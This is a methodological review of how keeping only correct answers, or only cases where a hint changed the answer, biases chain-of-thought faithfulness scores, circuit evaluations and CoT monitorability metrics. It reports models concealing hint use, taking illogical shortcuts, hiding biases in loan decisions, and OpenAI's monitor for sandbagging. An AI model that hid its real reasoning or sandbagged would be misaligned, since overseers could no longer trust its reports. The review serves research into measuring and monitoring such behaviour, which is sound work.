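The denominator is the model's overall accuracy, and the sign of the gap depends only on g₁ − g₀. Keeping only correct answers overstates compliance if relying on the reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, and understates it if relying on the reasoning makes a correct answer less likely.

This explains the earlier reversed ranking, in which model A's true rate of 0.45 rises to 0.504 among correct answers and model B's falls from 0.70 to 0.308. On these very hard tasks, the chance of a correct answer is 100% with both the shortcut and the reasoning, 80% with the shortcut alone, 5% with neither and 0.1% with the reasoning alone. Model A has a shortcut in 90% of cases, so it is right 90% of the time when it relies on its reasoning and 72.5% of the time when it does not, and the filter raises its score. Model B has a shortcut in only 1% of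 cases, so it is right 1.1% of the time when it relies on its reasoning and 5.75% when it does not. The filter therefore removes most of the cases in which model B relied on its reasoning, which lowers its score.

The example is unusual because the models' overall accuracies are so far apart, at 80% for model A and 2.5% for model B. An evaluator who gave each model 1,000 tasks would be comparing about 800 correct answers with about 25, and would probably notice the difference.

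The theory does not describe the models that Pan and Pan tested. They fitted a simpler version, in which either route always gives the right answer and a model with neither is always wrong. Every compliant case is then correct, so the correct-only rate should equal the compliance rate divided by the accuracy. For GLM-5.3 that is 50.7 / 51.5, or 98%, but the measured rate was 58%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is an impossible 109%. Across the four models, the predicted gaps between the correct-only and compliance rates are 6 to 12 times the observed ones. The simpler version fails because it rules out compliance after a wrong answer, which occurred 208 times with GLM-5.3.

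Pan and Pan also detected no shortcuts in the main runs. They had planted a cue, a stated answer that might be right or wrong, and looked for responses that gave the cued answer and either mentioned the cue or were wrong. But 72% of the cues were correct, and this check would have missed any model that silently copied a correct cue, so shortcuts may still have contributed to the gaps.

In a separate and much smaller probe, Pan and Pan told models outright to rely on a "definitive" value that was in fact wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all 12 usable cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in all 6, Kimi K3 in 2 of 6 and GLM-5.2 in none of 5. In one of these cases, the model worked out the right number in its reasoning but answered with the planted one. A correct-only filter would discard this case, even though the reasoning plainly does not match the answer.

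### Which published studies use the filter

Two of the 18 papers that Pan and Pan reviewed keep only correct answers in an analysis of the reasoning itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) does this in its Putnam analysis. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies which steps of a chain of thought affect the answer. According to the review, its analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, uses only correct reasoning.

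Other papers in the review kept only correct answers for narrower purposes. Lyu and colleagues did so when people rated how plausible the reasoning was, Turpin and colleagues when choosing examples to print, and Tanneru and colleagues when choosing training examples. Lanham and colleagues, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, and Paul and colleagues included both right and wrong answers in their main tests. Some filters don't depend on correctness. Tutek and colleagues kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues kept those on which a hint had changed the answer.

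The review does not show how common the correct-only filter is, because Pan and Pan chose papers to illustrate different procedures rather than sampling the field. Estimating its prevalence would require sampling papers systematically and deciding what counts as one analysis.

In a second analysis, Bogdan and colleagues included both correct and incorrect answers. They took ten problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they generated one chain of thought that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. Because each problem appears in both groups, differences in problem difficulty cannot explain differences between the correct and incorrect reasoning. However, the even split between right and wrong answers is artificial, and ten problems of middling difficulty provide little evidence about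 very easy or very hard ones.

The Putnam analysis shows the filter more clearly. Arcuschin and colleagues began with 326 problems and kept the 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They gave these to six models from late 2024 and early 2025, discarded every wrong answer, and searched the remaining solutions for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts. These are steps where the model makes a clearly invalid deduction that helps it towards its answer, without acknowledging it. For example, one solution tried a single case for n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

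A language model flagged candidate steps, and one of the researchers checked them by hand, confirming such a shortcut in 13 of the 69 correct solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (18.8%). When the same model reasoned at length before answering, 5 of its 114 correct solutions contained one (4.4%). The two rates cover different sets of problems, because the model solved many more when it reasoned at length. If shortcuts are more common on harder problems, including these additional problems should have raised the second rate, so keeping only correct solutions probably does not explain why it was lower.

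### A faithfulness score that tracked accuracy without a filter

A faithfulness score can depend on accuracy even when every case is scored. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues proposed comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning, which suggests that it was written to justify an answer already reached. They used the share of unchanged answers as a measure of unfaithfulness.

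Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested this measure on three families of open models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They noticed that some weak models kept choosing the same letter regardless of the question, which made their answers look stable. To correct for this, they divided each model's score by how often it chose the same letter after they shuffled the options, when it answered without written reasoning.

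Before the correction, the score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Afterwards the relationship was strong (R² = 0.74), and the more accurate models looked less faithful. An example with four options shows why. A model that always chooses A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and also before and after the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always knows the answer also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but after a random shuffle the right option has the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 1 / 0.25, or 4. The correction removes the effect of habitually choosing the same letter, and the corrected score largely measures the ability to answer without written reasoning.

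Bentham and colleagues averaged over every question, so keeping only correct answers cannot explain the link. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning in individual responses, was built partly because existing methods still "often conflate faithfulness with" correctness. According to Pan and Pan's review, the benchmark contains both correct and incorrect responses.

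### The case for keeping only correct answers

Arcuschin and colleagues give a good reason for keeping only correct answers. A wrong answer often results from a mistake in reasoning, and written reasoning that contains the mistake is still faithful if the model really did reason that way. They hoped to find cases in which the written argument was flawed but the model had reached the right answer some other way.

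Their own data allow a test of this reasoning. They took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced a confirmed shortcut and had it solve each one twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 (65%) contained an illogical shortcut, including 5 of the 13 correct solutions and 12 of the 13 wrong ones. If they had analyzed only the correct solutions, they would have found a rate of 38% and missed 12 of the 17 solutions with shortcuts.

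The sample is small, and the problems were chosen because the model had already taken a shortcut on them, so neither rate applies to Putnam problems in general. Some of the 12 shortcuts in wrong solutions may also be the honest mistakes that the filter was meant to exclude. Arcuschin and colleagues still acknowledge that the result is evidence against the idea that such shortcuts occur mainly in correct answers, and that shortcuts in wrong answers can meet their definition.

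A direct test for honest mistakes would make the filter unnecessary. The closest the paper comes is having the models judge their own steps in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a step clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions with a confirmed shortcut, which suggests that it could recognise the error. But it also did so in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so this check cannot yet replace the filter.

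*CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines*, written for people who check labels on reasoning steps, gives a different argument. Some questions have known intermediate steps that a model "must have performed" to answer correctly. A correct answer is then evidence that the model performed those steps, and evaluators can compare the written reasoning with them. A wrong answer doesn't provide that evidence. The argument holds unless the model can reach the answer by a shortcut, such as remembering it, which is a real possibility on public benchmarks. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro could supply a missing measurement from a 1997 Putnam problem when given only the opening words.

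Another objection, raised earlier, is that a model may comply by coincidence after a wrong answer. In Pan and Pan's experiment, the four models complied on 38% to 51% of the tasks they had first got wrong. Luck is unlikely to explain so many cases in arithmetic, because the new answer has to match one particular whole number. More likely, the model made a slip the first time and did not repeat it, especially if the slip was in the step that the edit replaced. The objection is much stronger for yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right.

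The filter cannot be used to study some kinds of unfaithfulness. In their other main experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first question it compared hemispheres, and for the second it argued that "south of" means little between continents. GPT-4o mini showed a systematic bias of this kind on 13% of the 4,834 pairs. When a model gives the same answer to both questions, one answer must be wrong, so an evaluator who kept only pairs with two correct answers would find none of this kind of unfaithfulness.

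Keeping only correct answers is easiest to defend when the conclusion is also limited to correct answers. For the Putnam result, it is fair to say that at least 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions contain an illogical shortcut, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. That claim doesn't cover the 146 problems the model got wrong, where the reruns suggest that shortcuts may be at least as common.

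## Keeping only correct answers when testing circuits

Some researchers keep only correct answers when they study written reasoning, and this is closer to standard practice in research on circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that researchers believe carries out a behaviour, and they usually test it on prompts that the full model gets right. The test therefore doesn't show whether the circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes.

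### How researchers test a circuit

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the model does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text.

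Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a typical test:

1. *Corrupt the prompt.* The researchers change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that the sentence no longer favours either Mary or John.
2. *Run the full model on both versions.* They record its internal activity and its logit difference, which is the raw score it gives "Mary" minus the one it gives "John".
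3. *Run the original prompt through the circuit.* They replace every signal from outside the circuit with the signal recorded on the corrupted prompt, so that only the circuit has information about who gave the book.
4. *Compare the results.* If the average logit difference is b for the full model, b′ for the corrupted prompts and m for the circuit, the score is (m − b′) / (b − b′).

If b is 3, b′ is 0 and m is 2.7, the circuit recovers 90% of the model's preference for the right name. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of this preference using 1–2% of the model's connections.

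### Why researchers choose prompts the model gets right

The score measures how much of a preference the circuit recovers. If the model has no preference for the right answer, there is nothing to recover, and the division becomes unstable because b and b′ are almost equal. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, that a model should generally do a task well for the analysis to be meaningful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a check, run before the circuit search, that the model answers correctly often enough.

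Some researchers go further and drop individual prompts. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested whether four models predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". The models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs. "Following standard practice", Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs each model got right, and of those, only the ones where it separated the two sentences by more than 0.5 logits. Their score divides by this separation, so the threshold keeps the score stable. But their main results leave out the roughly half of pairs that each model got wrong.

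### Separate scores for successes and errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the errors too. They give each prompt a fixed list of candidate answers, such as the two names in the sentence, and count the candidate with the highest score as the model's choice. A prompt is an error if that choice differs from the right answer. They find the circuit's choice in the same way and calculate two rates:

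- *Agreement on correct prompts* is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives.
- *Agreement on errors* is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. The right answer counts as a disagreement here, and so does a different wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and a circuit agrees with it on 95% of those and on 30% of the 100 errors. The circuit matches the model on 855 + 30 = 885 prompts, or 88.5%. If the model's accuracy is a, the overall agreement is 0.95a + 0.30(1 − a), so it depends heavily on the model:

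| Model's accuracy | Agreement on all prompts | Selection gap from keeping correct prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | +32.5 |
| 70% | 75.5% | +19.5 |
| 90% | 88.5% | +6.5 |
| 99% | 94.35% | +0.65 |

The circuit is equally bad at reproducing errors in every row. Scoring every case removes the filter's bias here, as it does in tests of written reasoning. But if the model is 99% accurate, the problem still doesn't show in the unfiltered score because there are so few errors to count. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately, with the number of prompts behind each.

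### How well circuits reproduce errors

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on eight combinations of task and model, using only models that are small by current standards. In one, GPT-2 small identified indirect objects. In another, a four-layer model completed the documentation of a Python function by choosing the next argument from 14 names. The other six came from MIB and used Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B on school science questions or subtraction. They left out tasks with almost no errors, such as addition, where the model made only seven errors.

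For the indirect-object task they tested Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three looked for circuits that match the model's full output, right or wrong. These are the results when the researchers replaced the signals outside the circuit with averages over other prompts:

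| Circuit | Preference recovered | Agreement, correct prompts | Agreement, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing at random between the two candidate names would match half of the model's errors, and all four circuits do worse than that. The model chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so the hand-built circuit agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts even though it fails to match 85% of the errors.

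The number of errors also depends on the scoring. Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small produce any word and found that it was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for a different set of prompts. Restricting the choice to two names therefore misses some failures that other tests would count.

The gap between the two rates varies widely between tasks. On the Python task, where the model is wrong 35% of the time, the hand-built circuit agrees with the model on 77.1% of the prompts the model answers correctly and 35.8% of those it gets wrong. The EAP-IG circuit's rates are 65.6% and 69.4%, so it has no such gap. A small gap can also be a bad sign, because it can result from lower agreement on correct answers. When the researchers used signals from a single corrupted prompt instead of averages, the hand-built circuit's gap on this task shrank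 from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

Having too few errors in the prompts used to find a circuit may explain only part of its lower agreement with the model on errors. On the harder science questions, errors made up 38% of the prompts used to find Gemma's circuits, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.3% of correct prompts and only 54.4% of errors. In a separate test on indirect objects, giving errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

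Close calls may also explain why circuits agree with the model less often on its errors. When a model barely prefers one answer, it is more likely to be wrong, and a small disturbance is more likely to change its choice. Closeness would then contribute to both the errors and the disagreement, like difficulty in the tests of written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model's top two candidates were about equally close. For Llama on the harder science questions, circuits with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct prompts but only 46.7% of the paired ones. That is below the 54.9% on errors, so closeness could account for the whole gap. It explains little of the gap on indirect objects, where the hand-built circuit still agreed on 94.9% of the paired correct prompts and 14.8% of the paired errors.

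In that task the circuit was missing parts that cause errors. Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions in the sentence and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of a similar structure, agreement on errors was at most 41.3%.

Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence. In one, Courtney gives Sara a bone and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

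### The right answer and the model's answer

When a test keeps only the prompts that the model gets right, matching the model's answer is the same as giving the right answer. The test therefore cannot distinguish a circuit that explains the model from one that is merely good at the task. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose each prompt has two candidate answers. The circuit then gives the right answer on 855 of the model's successes and on the 70 errors it fails to reproduce. Its accuracy is 92.5%, higher than the model's 90%, but those 70 right answers make it a worse explanation of the model, which got those prompts wrong.

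A program that looks up the right answer contains no information about the network. It would still match the model on all 900 successes, for an overall agreement of 90%, which is higher than the circuit's 88.5%.

Mueller and colleagues separate the two aims with two measures. One rewards circuits that help the model perform well. The other measures how far the circuit's preference is from the full model's, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, recommends the distance measure for explaining a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. But both measures use a ratio of scores, and a circuit with a good average ratio can still disagree with the model on individual prompts. On the harder science questions, Gemma's circuits had a distance of only 0.05, where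 0 is perfect, although this measure gives most of its weight to large circuits.

### How an average ratio hides failures

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on 99 prompts and −1 on one prompt, which it gets wrong. A circuit has a difference of 3 on the same 99 prompts and +1 on the last. The circuit's average divided by the model's is 298 / 296, or 100.7%, so the circuit looks almost perfect even though it doesn't reproduce the model's only error. Mismatches can also cancel out on prompts the model gets right. If the model's difference is 2 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit recovers 100% of the average difference, but 200% on the first prompt and 0% on the second.

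Wang and colleagues' circuit originally scored 87%, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score varied widely between prompts. When they calculated the percentage for each prompt separately, the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities, because the denominator is then close to zero. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

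A circuit can even get a high ratio when it contradicts the model. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice test in which the model slightly disfavoured the right option (−0.04) and the circuit favoured it (+0.10). The standard ratio was 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance. Wu and Barez propose a score that penalises deviations in either direction and cannot fall below zero, and this circuit scores 0 on it.

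### Circuits as explanations of a competence

One can defend testing only on correct answers by arguing that a circuit is meant to explain how the model does the task when it succeeds, so the model's errors fall outside the claim. This aim is reasonable, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as valid alongside the aim of explaining everything that affects the model's output.

There is also evidence that a competence can be a real and separate part of a network. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why models write the wrong number of closing brackets in code. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right number almost 100% of the time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. Errors occurred when less reliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Locating the reliable components was useful, because strengthening them raised some models'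 accuracy from 0% to around 100%.

The same result shows why a competence circuit is not enough to predict failures. A circuit made only of the reliable components would predict success even on prompts where the other components outweigh them and the model gets the answer wrong. Someone using the circuit on a new prompt often doesn't know whether the model's answer is right, so they can't tell whether the explanation applies.

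Diagnosing a failure also requires looking at errors. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The researchers had suspected that the model had too few relevant neurons for the sums it got wrong, but on average it had more for these than for the sums it got right. The neurons just gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers could not have ruled out their first explanation by testing only sums the model got right.

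Finally, the reply does not cover safety guarantees, which have to hold on every input. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuits differ most from the full model. In the indirect-object task, many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A developer who relied on the circuit would not be monitoring those components.

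## Selecting cases by how the model responds to a changed prompt

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning mentions an outside influence on its answer, such as a hint about what the answer is. This test requires cases in which the influence affected the answer. To find them, researchers change the prompt and keep the cases in which the answer also changes, whether or not it is correct.

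### The hint test

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the researcher keeps the case and checks whether the reasoning mentions that the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of kept cases in which it does. The researcher drops cases where the model answers B both times or C both times, because neither result shows that the hint had an effect.

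In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, while others gave the model an answer it was not supposed to have. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of the cases they kept, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A model that is sure of B is unlikely to change its answer, so the kept cases probably come mostly from questions on which it was unsure. The 25% rate therefore covers only planted hints that succeeded and excludes those the model considered and rejected.

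Some of the kept cases are also there by chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer B once and C the next time without any hint. Chen and colleagues correct for this using the rate of switches to options other than the hinted one. Suppose the model switches from its first answer to the hinted option in 30% of cases and to some other option in 10%. With four options, there are two others, so the model switches to each in an average of 5% of cases. If it switches to the hinted option by chance equally often, 5 of the 30 percentage points are due to chance, and the hint accounts for 25/30, or 83%, of the switches to that option. Dividing a raw admission rate of 25% by 0.83 gives a corrected rate of 30%. In general, if a question has n options and the model switches to the hinted option at rate p and to the other options at a combined rate q, the hint's share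 is 1 − q / ((n − 2)p).

This correction assumes that accidental switches fall evenly on the other options. But a model may switch between B and C and never choose A or D. If the hint points to C, accidental switches to C are more common than the correction assumes, so the corrected score is too low. If the hint points to D, the score is too high.

### Answers the model would have given anyway

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues avoid the assumption about even switching. They run each question many times with and without the hint, and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer. Suppose this rate is p₁ = 0.6 with the hint and p₀ = 0.2 without it. Then 100 runs with the hint produce 60 hinted answers, and 100 runs without it produce 20. At least 40 of the 60 must be due to the hint, since only up to 20 might have occurred anyway.

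Bürger and colleagues explain why rerunning each of the 60 responses without the hint, using the same random seed, does not reliably show which ones the hint influenced. Removing the hint slightly changes the probability of each next word, even if the hint is irrelevant to the answer, and one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning. The answer may then change although the hint had no real influence. Two seeds can even produce the same chain of thought with the hint and different answers without it, so identical reasoning would count as influenced in one run and uninfluenced in the other. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, does not solve the problem.

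Researchers can still describe the 60 responses as a group. Epidemiologists use a quantity called the excess fraction:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here R is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667, the smallest share of the hinted answers that can be due to the hint. Guan and colleagues divide the admission rate by R and cap the result at 1:

score = min(1, admission rate / R)

If the reasoning contains an admission of the hint in 24 of the 60 hinted answers (40%), the score is 0.4 / 0.667 = 0.6, because at least 40 of the 60 should contain one.

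R can be well below the share of responses in which the model used the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that follows a correct hint 80% of the time and, independently, would find the right answer 25% of the time without help. With the hint it is right 85% of the time, so R is 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%. But it followed the hint in 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of its right answers. The difference comes from cases where it followed the hint but would have been right without it. With an admission rate of 71%, this model would get a perfect score, even though it would fail to mention the hint in at least a quarter of the cases where it followed it.

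With enough runs, a score below 1 is therefore good evidence that the reasoning omits influences. A model that scores 1 has only reached the minimum.

### How much the score reveals about cause

Developers often want to know how frequently a monitor catches a hint that changed the model's answer. Fu and colleagues call this causal recall. It is the share of responses the monitor flags among those where the model gives the hinted answer but would not have done so without the hint.

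Suppose the monitor flags every response with an admission, which is 24 of the 60 in the example. If all 24 are among the 40 that needed the hint, causal recall is 24/40, or 60%. But a model can also cite a hint that merely agreed with what it already thought. If the monitor flags all 20 of the responses that would have occurred anyway, only 4 flags are left for the other 40, and causal recall is 10%. Fu and colleagues prove that, with a for the share of hinted answers flagged,

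max(0, (a + R − 1) / R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, a / R)

The usual score is the upper limit, so it can overstate how often a monitor catches influences that mattered. Guan, Xie and Baker of OpenAI published equivalent limits in October 2026.

The proof assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the hint, with the same model, question, sampling settings, grader and monitor. The hint must also raise the rate of the hinted answer. In some runs, the hint may stop the model from giving that answer, in which case more than 40 of the 60 responses depended on the hint. If all 60 did, causal recall is 24/60, or 40%, which is still inside the range. Without further assumptions, the rates do not make any value in the range more likely than another.

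The width of the range depends heavily on p₀. Every row below has 60 hinted answers in 100 runs, of which the monitor flags 24:

| Hinted answers without the hint (p₀) | Fewest of the 60 due to the hint | Lower limit on causal recall | Upper limit (usual score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

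The usual score rises from 0.40 to 1.00 although the monitor flags the same share of responses throughout. When the hint gives the right answer, a more capable model tends to have a higher p₀, so it can score higher than a less capable one even if its reasoning is no more open about the hint. If the hints point to answers the model never gives on its own, the limits coincide, but the result then applies only to such answers.

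### Which responses count as harmless

The score measures only recall. Guan and colleagues multiply it by the geometric mean of two specificities to get a composite score, g-mean². The first specificity is the share of responses the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint was present but the model gave another answer. The second is the share it leaves unflagged when there was no hint. Suppose the monitor flags 4 of the 40 responses that gave another answer when the hint was present, and none of the 100 responses without the hint. The specificities are 0.90 and 1.00, so with a recall of 0.6 the composite is 0.6 × √(0.90 × 1.00) = 0.57.

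Bürger and colleagues leave out specificity because they doubt that these experiments supply genuine harmless cases. Their monitor has to identify which facts about a patient influenced a diagnosis. If the prompt includes a laboratory value and the model gives a diagnosis other than the expected one, the value may have led the model to that diagnosis, so flagging the response could be correct. Responses to prompts without the value cannot have been influenced by it, but they are too easy. Models often begin by restating the prompt, so a monitor could do well on these responses by checking whether the reasoning repeats the value.

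Part of this dispute is about what the monitor should predict. If it should predict whether the model gave the hinted answer because of the hint, then any response with a different answer is harmless by definition, and the composite is defensible. The objection holds if the monitor should predict whether the hint affected the model's thinking at all, since a response with a different answer might then not be harmless.

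Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that, because they leave out specificity, a model that called every fact in the prompt influential would get a perfect score. They checked their language-model judge against 498 labels that they made by hand and found 93% to 95% agreement. This is evidence that the judge does not flag indiscriminately, but a model could still name facts that did not influence it.

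Of the two specificities, Fu and colleagues include only the one from responses with the hint in their composite, because the other hardly varied between their models. They compute the composite twice, once with each limit on causal recall. Even the lower version is not fully causal, because its specificity leaves out responses that gave the hinted answer but would have given it without the hint.

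They used both versions to evaluate training that encourages models to disclose influences. Across 27 comparisons, covering three models, three training methods and three monitors, the version with the usual score improved in all 27 and the version with the lower limit improved in 26. The two can disagree on individual tasks. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one method raised Qwen3.5-4B's usual composite by 12 points but lowered the other by 6. The average improvement therefore looks fairly solid, but the result for that task depends on which flagged answers the hint caused.

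### Questions on which the hint had no effect

Researchers drop questions where p₁ is no higher than p₀, because the score is undefined for them. But they only have estimates of the two rates, so chance can make an ineffective hint look effective.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compares the same model at three settings and keeps only the questions on which a hint has a positive estimated effect at all three. Each estimate is based on four responses with the hint and four without. If the model would answer a question correctly half the time with or without the hint, the estimate at a single setting will still be positive 36% of the time. Requiring a positive estimate at all three settings lowers this to about 5%, if the runs are independent. It also ensures that the model is tested on the same questions at every setting,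 but the comparison then applies only to questions on which the hint seemed to work at every setting.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such questions misled OpenAI. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a monitor can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Late in a training run, the monitorability score fell as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging, but the model was mostly making ordinary mistakes, which involve no sandbagging to detect. The average effect of the intervention had fallen towards zero, and many of the wrong answers on the remaining questions weren't the ones the prompt had suggested.

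OpenAI now requires the changed prompt to have a clearly positive effect, and uses one set of responses to choose the questions and another to score them. From about step 600 of the training run, too few questions qualify for OpenAI to report a score. There had seemed to be enough under the old filter because it kept questions on which the changed prompt was ineffective.

### Keeping answers that do not change

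*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the opposite filter, keeping only the questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning.

If an experimenter deletes a fact from the written reasoning, the fact may still be stored in the model and affect its answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore train the model to make one step of its reasoning less likely, which is meant to remove the information behind that step. They then ask for the answer without any written reasoning. They repeat this for each step, starting from the original model every time, and count the chain of thought as faithful if removing at least one step changes the answer. They also check that the model's answers to 20 other questions stay mostly the same, because a changed answer to the original question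 would mean little if the training had damaged the model in general.

The filter is there because the model generates the reasoning in one condition, but the test measures its answer in another. Tutek and colleagues argue that they can confidently assume the model used the same reasoning in both conditions only if the two answers agree. That is a good reason to restrict the test, although different reasoning can still lead to the same answer.

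The share of faithful chains ranged from 22% to 71% across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the training may fail to remove a step, or the model may have another valid way to reach its answer. In most comparisons, the rates were higher than those from an older test that inserts a mistake into the written reasoning, which suggests that the older test misses some faithful reasoning.

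These rates apply only to questions where writing out the reasoning did not change the answer. The test drops the other questions, where the written reasoning is most likely to have contributed something. Phi-3, one of the four models, answered 61% of the sports questions correctly without written reasoning and 79% with it, so the test must have dropped at least 18% of its answers. The results therefore cannot show how faithful reasoning is when a model depends on writing it out.

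*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) combines the two filters by applying the unlearning test to cases that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The two tests can disagree because a model might take its answer from the hint and also rely on a fact in its reasoning, so removing that fact could change the answer. However, the combined sample includes only cases where the model gave the hinted answer both with and without written reasoning and did not admit using the hint, so a rate measured on it would not apply to hinted answers in general.

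To find out which faithfulness tests work, researchers need cases where they already know how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing metrics with known ground truth. This requirement also limits which cases researchers can use, because for most ordinary questions nobody can establish how a large model reached its answer. Failing on the known cases is a serious problem for a metric, but a metric that passes could still fail on other cases.

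### Screening out influences the model already mentions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for influences that models do not mention. They had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model proposed factors that might sway the decisions, such as gender or tone of writing, and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They count a factor as a hidden influence if it changes the acceptance rate by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning mentions it in at most 30% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

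In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved another with the same finances but a different religious affiliation. It described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the first, but said creditworthiness outweighed them when approving the second. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

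To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues screen the factors before testing them. They drop any factor that a model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. The share dropped varies greatly by task, and the ranges below cover the seven models:

| Task | Factors entering the screen | Share dropped before testing | Hidden influences found per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 90 | 9–26% | 1–6 |
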